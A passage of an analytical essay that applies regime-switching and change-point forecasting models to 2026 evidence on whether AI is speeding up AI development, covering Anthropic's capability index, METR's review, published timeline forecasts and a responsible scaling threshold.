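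Anthropic was more confident that AI had not caused the bend. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly two years of progress in one because of automated research, so the cause mattered as well as the pace. Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Staff who had worked on the advances said that they came from human research, without much help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope measured what earlier models had contributed to building Mythos Preview, and those models were less capable.
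- Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic checked them. In some cases it had carried out a human's plan reliably.

The interviews are the most direct evidence for Anthropic's conclusion and the hardest for outsiders to check, because the company withheld the details of the advances. Even if the conclusion was right, it did not show whether the pace would last, since a human discovery can raise capability once or lead to further gains. Todd's suggested explanations, such as a fluke or an unusually large training run, also remained possible.

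A regime-switching filter gives a rough estimate of how strongly the April score pointed to the fast regime. The running example's normal and fast paces, 14 and 28 points a year, are close to Anthropic's 15.5 and 28.8 and would produce gains of 2.3 and 4.7 points over 61 days. If the chance of the fast regime was 20% beforehand, and the noise was all measurement error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a gain of 8 points raises that chance to 57%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, which the large error bars might justify, the chance rises only to 33%.

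Up to this point, the assumption about persistence makes no difference, but it changes the forecast for the following quarter. With independent states, the forecast is again 20%. With persistent states, it is 48% under the smaller error and 29% under the larger one.

### An ordinary model nine days later

Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April. In its system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it, within the range of error.

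This result could support a forecast that the jump would fade, but it may also reflect model size, because Mythos Preview was probably a much larger model. If its size added about 5 points, both scores would fit an unchanged pace of progress among models of the same size. The jump would then be a one-time step in the company's record, caused by the introduction of a larger type of model.

Opus 4.7 also came too early to test whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had probably used Mythos Preview before its announcement, but most of the work on Opus 4.7 must have been finished by then.

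The filter's estimate depends on which series the forecaster uses. Opus 4.7 did not beat the company record, so it does not change a series of records, and the probability of the fast regime stays at 57%. It also did not affect Anthropic's slope ratio. A series of Opus models alone excludes Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7's gain of about 3.6 points in 70 days lowers the probability of the fast regime from 20% to 17%.

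In late April, the choice between two reasonable series changed the probability of a faster pace by 40 percentage points, more than the choice between independent and persistent states did. A better filter would use both models and include an unknown advantage for the larger one. It would then attribute much of the April surprise to that advantage, and the probability of a faster pace would be between the two figures.

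### From "not yet" to "about twice"

Anthropic continued to track the AECI, and the July system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) has a section on the AECI's trajectory. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

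METR later read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report in August would not have known how close the decision was.

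The published speedup estimates kept rising. Mowshowitz notes that the late-September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that a card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest line, gave about 1.7. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Entering each of these figures in a filter as a new observation would be a mistake, because estimates of the pace since late 2025 reuse most of the same scores. Each later estimate adds only the models released since the previous one. A forecaster who multiplied the odds each time a card reported a speedup would count Mythos Preview repeatedly.

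### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training metrics, computing power, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

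METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements. It could date those models by the day most employees gained access. Dating all models the same way is important because an analyst who used public launch for released models and staff access for internal ones would place the internal models too early and make recent progress look too fast.

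METR published its assessment on 5 November. In its main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new slope was about 29 points a year, almost exactly what the break at Opus 4.5 had implied in April, while the break at Opus 4.6 had implied a slope more than twice as steep.

The interval leaves out some important sources of uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Given an earlier pace of about 15 points a year, these speedups imply a new pace of anywhere from 17 points a year, barely a change, to 44.

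The result also depends on the comparison group. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations of the gap:

- Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated. In that case, the low starting pace makes 1.9 too high.
- Other companies' models may be more tuned to benchmarks than Anthropic's. Their scores would then be a poor guide to Anthropic's real improvement, and 1.4 could be too low.

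The time needed to confirm the speedup depends heavily on whether the true figure is nearer 1.9 or 1.4. If the noise matches the running example and the old pace is known, a 1.9-fold speedup takes about four quarters to detect reliably, while a 1.4-fold speedup takes about 20. METR had four quarters of data after October 2025.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Better performance on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to open-ended work.

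### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup in October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Taken literally, the 80% estimate means that AI added 0.72 times the old pace and everything else added 0.18. Without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

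AI's role in the speedup is much less certain than the speedup itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR lacked decisive evidence about that role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently.

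METR treated the staff's informal estimate of a 12-fold speedup as very loose evidence. Someone who prepares experiments much faster may still have to wait for computing power, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere.

Readers can't examine the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could state where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

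METR's account differs from the explanation Anthropic gave in April, but the two are compatible. They refer to different periods, and a speedup that began with human research could later depend mainly on AI. A hidden-state model with only a normal and a fast regime tracks how fast scores rise, not why, so it would show the fast regime continuing through that change. A forecaster would still need to know the cause to estimate how long the speedup might last.

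### A step alone, or a step and a steeper slope

The strongest public evidence against a one-time step comes from the unreleased models. If Mythos Preview had only raised the level, later models would have kept improving at about 15 points a year, and after half a year they would have been about 7 points below a line rising at 29 points a year. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could support one step and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

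That does not rule out a jump together with a lasting change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the scores well. Because training takes time and researchers have to learn to use new tools, dprkay expected better models to affect research only after a delay. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview raised the ratio to 1.69.

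The two descriptions almost agree about the past year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, METR's line gains 29 points between October 2025 and October 2026. The description with a step gains 26, from six months at 15 points a year, a step of about 6 points and six months at 25 points a year. Because the step accounts for the most striking part of the record, less of the gain has to come from a higher pace. The forecasts for the following year are 29 points from METR's line and 25 from the description with a step, unless another step occurs.

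Each description is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, which seems to count against a step caused by an unusually large model. dprkay thought METR's statement might refer only to the change of slope, but still found it hard to believe that there had been no jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the long-run trend implied, while Opus 4.7 used less.

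The later Opus models suggest that the larger type's advantage may not be fixed. Their scores rose by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the line through the Mythos models. At those rates, a 5-point gap would close in roughly eight to ten months, and Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line. dprkay suggests that the smaller models were catching up through distillation, which means learning from the larger model's outputs. If so, the Opus line's pace would be temporary, even if the company's overall pace remained high.

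dprkay's own view is that the speedup was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. Such a path would be closer to a drifting pace than to a switch between two regimes. The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also allows for a single straight line, with random errors that happen to match what people expected to see.

### One speedup for each company

Anthropic's speedup may not be a sign of AI-driven research if, as nostalgebraist suggests, large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. The frontier's speedup in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, which then held the lead long enough that its trend and the industry's looked almost identical. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024, and their later speedup is visible on the public index without any internal scores.

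On this account, the frontier's pace has doubled only once, so it is not four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist also notes that nobody credited AI agents with the first speedup, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's break looks similar, with a sudden doubling and a roughly straight line on either side, so agents may not be needed to explain it either.

METR's findings partly support this argument. METR finds that non-AI factors played a large role in late 2025, when nostalgebraist places the break, and acknowledges that Anthropic's relatively slow growth beforehand could exaggerate the speedup. But the argument holds only if Anthropic scaled up the training late, because it had offered a reasoning model since February 2025.

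The two accounts conflict for October 2026, since METR attributes most of the speedup to AI by then. The AECI can't be used to tell which is right, because we would expect a straight line at 29 points a year whether reinforcement learning had caused the whole change or its effect had faded while AI's help grew to replace it. METR's reasons for attributing the speedup to AI are redacted.

OpenAI's models provide some evidence that reasoning was not the only thing that changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 of them predict a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Their log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

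These measurements were taken on base models, before the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, so a late effect of reasoning training is an unlikely cause. OpenAI seems to have had a second speedup, which does not fit the idea that each company had only one. But better prediction of code is not the same as general capability, and in September GPT-6 Astra was still almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for the public index.

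The disagreement matters because each cause implies a different staying probability. Reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training compute that dprkay thinks the share may be impossible to double again. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the fast regime may be near its end. AI's help could keep growing, although Cotra argues that it has to grow just to maintain the present pace.

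### The filter in November

By November, a forecaster could add two more quarters of data to the April calculation. The table starts from the 57% probability reached after Mythos Preview and shows how it changes under three assumed paces of progress for the six months to October. The first is 28 points a year, close to METR's estimate. The others are 25 points a year for a step with a steeper slope and 15 for a step alone.

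| Gain in each of the two quarters | Independent: fast now | Independent: fast next quarter | Persistent: fast now | Persistent: fast next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points (faster pace) | 40% | 20% | 79% | 64% |
| 6.25 points (step and steeper slope) | 30% | 20% | 65% | 54% |
| 3.75 points (step alone) | 10% | 20% | 13% | 15% |

Only the persistent model's forecast for the next quarter changes. It is higher in November than in April because Anthropic's later models improved faster than the old pace. If they had improved at the old pace, the forecast would have returned to that pace.

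The later data also change the April estimate. If both later quarters brought 7 points, the smoothed probability that the regime was already fast in April is 84% in the persistent model, up from the filtered 57%. With independent states, it stays at 57%. An estimate of 57% was reasonable in April because the internal scores that justified the higher figure did not exist yet.

These numbers are illustrative because the staying probabilities come from the running example, not from Anthropic's record. The calculation also treats errors in consecutive gains as independent. If Mythos Preview had just received a lucky score, the next gain should have been unusually small, so continued large gains are slightly stronger evidence of a real speedup than the table suggests.

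### Whether regimes belong to companies or to the field

In April, the faster pace appeared to be limited to Anthropic, since outside analysts placed Mythos Preview close to the industry's trend. A model with one hidden state for the whole field would have classified Mythos Preview as an ordinary release, while a model of Anthropic's progress would have assigned a fairly high probability to a new regime, and both could have been right.

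A company's speedup affects the frontier's growth rate only when that company takes the lead. Suppose the leader scores 160 and gains 14 points a year, while a rival at 154 has just doubled its pace to 28 points a year. The rival closes the gap at 14 points a year and takes the lead after about five months, when the frontier's growth rate rises from 14 to 28 points a year. A filter given only record scores would therefore date the speedup about five months too late.

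Progress may have shifted to a faster rate in 2026. The highest score on the public index rose at about 28 points a year between Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, or 20 if 3 points of the gain came from refitting. Epoch's trend for the industry was 14 points a year. The estimate uses only two scores, each uncertain by several points.

If nostalgebraist is right, the frontier may now advance at Anthropic's pace. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up and after both had. Its lead should therefore raise the frontier's pace slightly above what OpenAI had set, rather than double it again. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with a larger rise.

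A separate hidden state for each company would represent this better than one state for the field. If three companies each have an independent 5% chance of entering a fast regime in a quarter, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. The chances are probably not independent, because researchers change employers, companies copy successful methods, and customers of one company can use its AI models in their own research. A speedup at one company should therefore raise the chance that others follow.

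A regime-switching model can allow for one company following another by letting a company's chance of switching to the fast regime depend on whether a rival is already in it. OpenAI's speedup came in mid-to-late 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, a delay of four or five quarters. That is about the average wait if the chance of following is 20% to 25% each quarter, though one case isn't enough for a reliable estimate.

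Each additional state also splits a short record into shorter pieces. Anthropic's line before Mythos Preview had only eight models, and no comparable internal scores are public for its rivals. One workable compromise is to give the field a common pace and let each company depart from it temporarily. Further gains at Anthropic alone would then raise the estimated pace for Anthropic, while similar gains at OpenAI or Google would raise it for the whole field.

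## What each assumption does to a forecast

A company that needs stronger security before its models reach a certain level has to know when they will reach it. Even if the pace is probably fast today, that date depends on how long the current regime lasts, so two forecasters who agree about everything up to now can still give different dates.

### From a probability to a date

In the running example, a gain of 8 points raised the filtered probability of the fast regime to 54%. A fast quarter brings 3.5 points more than a normal one on average, so the expected gain in any later quarter is

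3.5 + 3.5 × (probability that the quarter is fast).

For the next quarter, that probability is 20% with independent states, 45% with the persistent chain and 56% with the change-point model. The expected gains are 4.2, 5.1 and 5.5 points.

Looking further ahead means repeating the prediction step. If *q* is the probability of the fast regime, the step is

next *q* = *p*(normal → fast) + *k* × *q*, where *k* = *p*(fast → fast) − *p*(normal → fast).

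The probability stops changing when next *q* equals *q*, which happens at π = *p*(normal → fast) / (1 − *k*). Subtracting π from both sides of the step gives

next *q* − π = *k* × (*q* − π).

Each quarter therefore multiplies the distance from the long-run value by *k*. With *q*₀ as the starting probability, repeating this for *j* quarters gives Engel and Hamilton's formula:

*q*ⱼ = π + *k*^*j* × (*q*₀ − π).

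As before, *k* is 0 with independent states and 0.75 with the persistent chain, and π is 0.20 for both. In the change-point model, *k* is 0.95 and π is 1, because the fast regime is certain to arrive eventually and never ends.

Adding up the expected gains over *h* quarters gives

total = 3.5*h* + 3.5 × [π*h* + (*q*₀ − π) × *k*(1 − *k*^*h*) / (1 − *k*)].

To turn these totals into dates, suppose the record at the start of December 2026 is 174, Claude Fable 5.2's score. The last two columns show when the expected record reaches 194 and 214.

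| Assumption | Next quarter | One year | Two years | 194 | 214 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace for certain | 3.5 | 14.0 | 28.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Independent states | 4.2 | 16.8 | 33.6 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
| Persistent states | 5.1 | 19.2 | 36.8 | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| Change-point model | 5.5 | 22.3 | 45.7 | October 2027 | September 2028 |
| Fast pace for certain | 7.0 | 28.0 | 56.0 | August 2027 | May 2028 |

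The persistent chain's lead over independent states soon levels off. It cannot exceed 3.5 × 0.338 × 3, or about 3.6 points, where 0.338 is the initial distance from the long-run value and 3 is *k* / (1 − *k*). That is roughly one normal quarter's progress and brings distant forecast dates forward by about two and a half months. The multiplier rises steeply with persistence, from 3 when *k* is 0.75 to 9 when it is 0.90.

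The change-point model's lead over the persistent chain keeps growing, from less than two months at a level of 194 to about five months at 214. Whether a fast regime can end therefore matters little when forecasting the next few releases, but a great deal when forecasting several years ahead.

### Why the average may describe neither outcome

An expected gain of 19.2 points over a year does not mean that a gain near 19 points is likely. The total depends on how many of the four quarters are fast:

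| Fast quarters | Gain before luck | Independent states | Persistent states | Change-point model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| 1 | 17.5 | 41% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 21 | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 24.5 | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | 28 | under 1% | 23% | 56% |

Under the change-point model, there is a 94% probability that a year has either no fast quarters or only fast quarters. The average of 22.3 points falls between these two outcomes. The persistent chain spreads the probability more evenly, but still gives a 70% chance of one of the two extremes.

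The full forecast is a mixture of five bell curves, one for each row. If all the noise is luck in development, each curve has a standard deviation of 5 points for the year. The change-point forecast then has two peaks, near 15 and 28 points, with a shallow dip at about 19. The persistent forecast has one peak near 16 and a long shoulder above it. It would have a second peak if the noise were half as large.

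Planners often care most about the upper end of the forecast. The chance of gaining more than 25 points in the year is 8% with independent states, 24% with persistent states and 43% with the change-point model. The largest of these chances is more than five times the smallest, although the highest of the three averages is only a third above the lowest.

The average also depends on whether it is taken in points or in time horizons. At 5 points per doubling, the change-point model's expected gain of 22.3 points makes the time horizon 22 times as long. Converting each row of the table to a time horizon before averaging gives 31 times, even with luck left out, because the fastest years count for more in that average. Forecasters avoid this ambiguity by giving a median or the probabilities of several outcomes.

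A published forecast of AI research is similarly split. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this happens only if two rates of return are both above 1. The first measures how quickly AI models take over new research tasks, and the second measures how quickly the computing power they need for existing tasks falls. The central estimates are 3.45 and 1.07, but both 95% intervals extend well below 1.

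Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. Progress sped up without limit in 49% of the runs and eventually slowed down in nearly all the others. Steady growth requires the lower return to be exactly 1, so a forecaster who averaged the two outcomes would predict a future that almost never occurs in the model. Better data on efficiency progress would help more than averaging, because self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

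### Averaging over assumptions and future breaks

A forecaster who is unsure about persistence can weight the three models and combine their full distributions. With equal weights, the expected gain over the year is 19.4 points and the chance of more than 25 points is 25%. Differences between the models' average forecasts contribute less than a tenth of the combined variance, and the rest comes from the uncertainty within each model.

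Bayes' rule then updates the weights as new data arrive, just as it updates the regime probabilities. The original 8-point gain leaves the weights unchanged because it was equally probable under all three models. If the next quarter's gain is 7 points, the change-point model's weight rises only from 33% to 39%. After a full year of such quarters, the weights are 7% for independent states, 31% for the persistent chain and 62% for the change-point model.

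These three models still assume that the forecaster knows the two possible paces. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, drop that assumption. Their method, which a journal published in 2006, extends Chib's change-point model to breaks that have not yet happened:

1. Estimate the past breaks and the behaviour of the series in each regime.
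2. Treat those regimes as draws from one common distribution, and estimate its average and spread.
3. Calculate the chance of no new break, one new break or several before the forecast date.
4. After each simulated break, draw the new regime's behaviour from the common distribution.
5. Average the resulting forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, and repeat for different numbers of past breaks.

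In the running example, a fast regime is always followed by a pace of 3.5 points a quarter. This method might instead draw the next pace from a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The next regime would then have a 7% chance of being even faster than 7 points a quarter, which the two-regime model rules out.

The method also estimates how long the current regime will last. The expected staying probability is

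(*a* + *n*) / (*a* + *n* + *b* + 1),

where *n* is the number of periods so far and *a* and *b* express prior beliefs. Setting both to 0.5, as Pesaran and colleagues do for past regimes, and counting eight quarters of faster AI progress since September 2024, gives 0.85. The 1 in the formula counts the regime as if it had ended once. Without it, the answer would be 0.94, and the expected duration would rise from about 7 quarters to 18. With so little data, a small technical choice makes that much difference.

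Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They estimated six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast the following 60 months. The root mean squared error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years.

Allowing for new breaks improved the forecasts most after interest rates fell sharply. In 2001 and 2002, the rate was in the extreme tails of the no-new-break forecast two-thirds of the time, but never in those of the combined forecast. Averaging over the number of past breaks made almost no difference, because six was already the most likely number given the data. All these forecasts started from December 1997, so they test only one episode, in which a break did occur.

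Pesaran and colleagues expect a forecast that assumes no new breaks to do well when the current regime is long enough to estimate precisely and another break is unlikely. AI progress since late 2025 provides little data for a precise estimate, and nobody can be confident that another break is unlikely. A simpler precaution is to fit the trend to several periods, such as the last one, two and three years, and average the forecasts. Hashem Pesaran and Andreas Pick found in 2011 that this beat using a single period in almost all cases.

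### A better fit but similar predictions

Economists have compared regime-switching forecasts with simpler ones for more than three decades, with mixed results. Engel and Hamilton reported that their model of the dollar predicted better than a random walk, in which the best forecast is the latest value. In 1994, Charles Engel repeated the comparison for 18 exchange rates. The Markov-switching model fitted many of them well, but its squared forecast errors were no smaller than a random walk's. It showed some skill at predicting the direction of change.

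In 1998, Michael Clements and Hans-Martin Krolzig found a similar pattern in US output. Regime-switching models described the business cycle better than linear ones, but their advantage in forecasting was much less convincing. Robert Dacco and Steve Satchell offered an explanation in 1999. They argued that even a correct regime-switching model loses its advantage if forecasters misjudge the regime slightly too often.

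In the running example, that advantage is small. A forecaster who always predicts the long-run average of 4.2 points has a mean squared error of 8.2. Knowing the current regime with certainty could reduce the error of a one-quarter-ahead forecast by 13%, to 7.1, but that of a four-quarter-ahead forecast by only 2%. Most of the error comes from luck and measurement noise, which knowing the regime does not remove.

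Suppose the forecaster has to infer the regime and treats the more likely one as certain. The forecaster then predicts 6.3 points after a quarter that looks fast and 3.7 after one that looks normal. Misjudging 16% of quarters cancels the whole benefit, and classifying each quarter from its own gain, with a prior probability of 20%, misjudges almost exactly that share. Weighting the forecast by the regime probabilities instead preserves some of the benefit.

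Results from economics may understate how much regime-switching models can improve AI forecasts, because exchange rates are very noisy and recessions are short. If the pace of AI progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and stays there, a forecast that ignores the change will be 14 points too low after a year, nearly three times the standard deviation due to chance. The benefit of modeling the change depends on whether the faster pace lasts, which the forecaster does not know in advance.

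### Two forecasts that split the difference

In 2025, forecasters had to decide how much weight to give the faster pace that had begun the year before. Greenblatt's doubling times, 135 days for that year and 210 days historically, pointed to faster progress. But the data also seemed consistent with a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress closer to the old rate.

In August, Greenblatt forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the following two years. In doublings per year, that is a weighted average of the faster pace (42%) and the older one (58%). Greenblatt also lowered the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, partly because of the lack of very large jumps.

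Later models improved faster than this forecast predicted. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on METR's new tasks. From there, the frontier would have reached 9.6 hours by early April 2026 if it doubled every 170 days, or 12.4 hours if it doubled every 135 days. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview was higher than both, though its wide interval doesn't rule out either rate. The other 2026 measurements also fit the faster rate better.

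Todd made a similar compromise in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue or revert. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own.

The errors were largest on benchmarks. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. A forecast that the 80% time horizon would be six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, expected slower progress than Todd did.

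These results are a reason not to treat a return to the old pace as the cautious default. Someone preparing for powerful AI takes a larger risk by expecting progress to slow than by expecting it to continue. But the misses are not independent evidence that persistence is the better assumption, because the continuation of the fast regime explains many of them at once. A forecaster who had given the fast regime an even chance of continuing would have been wrong in the same direction on every benchmark.

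Todd also identifies a mistake about scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but the forecasters treated it as equal to one from 10% to 12%. Correcting this mistake would have raised the forecasts even at the same assumed pace. A midpoint can still be the best single number when two outcomes are equally likely, but the forecaster should publish both outcomes too.

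### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts several times a year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimates of the current doubling time for time horizons. Kokotajlo's fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. One reason was that new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Another was that METR had revised its set of tasks, so part of the change came from how time horizons are measured.

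*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes its August timelines as slightly shorter than before. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

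Three months later, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down.

Their simplest calculation extends the recent rate of improvement in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. It puts the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the inputs. It assumes that the recent pace continues unchanged until then, as in a change-point model whose fast regime has already begun.

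If progress returned to half that pace in November 2026, the remaining time would double and the dates would move to between March and July 2028. With the running example's staying probability of 0.80, expected progress would reach the milestone only two to three months later than under a constant fast pace. This is again an average of two very different outcomes, because the fast regime has only about an even chance of lasting three more quarters.

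In addition to persistence, the group's larger model includes the effect of better AI on the speed of research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and got a median date of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast moved later. Other methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The pace doesn't fall back to its old level in any of the methods they describe.

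Selecting futures this way treats 1.7 as a known figure, although METR's range for the overall speedup is 1.3 to 3. Before the report, even the group's fastest forecast put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more below 4%. Suppose a model's central forecast is a speedup of 1.3, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7, and METR's estimate has a typical error of about 25%. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives about 1.4. Raising the forecast to 1.7 makes sense only if the forecaster has also lost confidence in the model. Lifland and colleagues had lost confidence in theirs, and they discuss several possible reasons why it failed.

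Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change of view was in the right direction but may have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He objects to forecasts that are so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph, and argues that much of the evidence had been available for months. A persistent filter would have spread the revision over those months, since each new AI model that kept up the faster pace would have raised the probability a little.

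### When a company must expect doubled progress

The assumption about persistence also affects when a company must act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate, with automation of research plausibly a substantial cause. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in a year at the baseline rate, it grows 81-fold at the doubled rate, as much as in two baseline years.

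The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise have expected and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. This guards against false alarms, because a baseline from one slow stretch would make ordinary progress look exceptional.

Observing a doubling requires no assumption about whether it will last. METR's main estimate for the year to October 2026 was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval reflects a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has a little under a 40% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings and the policy together as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

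Expecting a doubling is different, because the forecast has to cover the coming year. In the running example, doubled progress means a total gain of 28 points. After the 8-point gain, the chance of reaching 28 is 3% with independent states, 15% with the persistent chain and 29% with the change-point model. None of the three models' average forecasts is close to 28 points.

The two models would give different forecasts even if the forecaster knew that the pace had doubled. The persistent chain would predict 22.5 points for the next year, 1.6 times the normal total, because the fast regime might end. The change-point model would predict 28, twice the normal total.

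Under the policy, it also matters whether the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration. A model with only a normal and a fast regime can't represent this, because its pace never exceeds that of the fast regime. The forecaster needs a third, faster regime or a model in which AI speeds up research more as it improves. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Greater acceleration is therefore possible, but its likelihood depends on how much more AI can contribute to research.

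The measures that the policy ties to this threshold, which include ambitious security research and complete logs of AI development inside the company, take time to put in place. A company that waits to observe a full year of doubled progress will start them after as much progress as two years would have brought at the old rate. Acting on an expectation could let it start most of a year earlier, at the risk of preparing for a pace that does not last.
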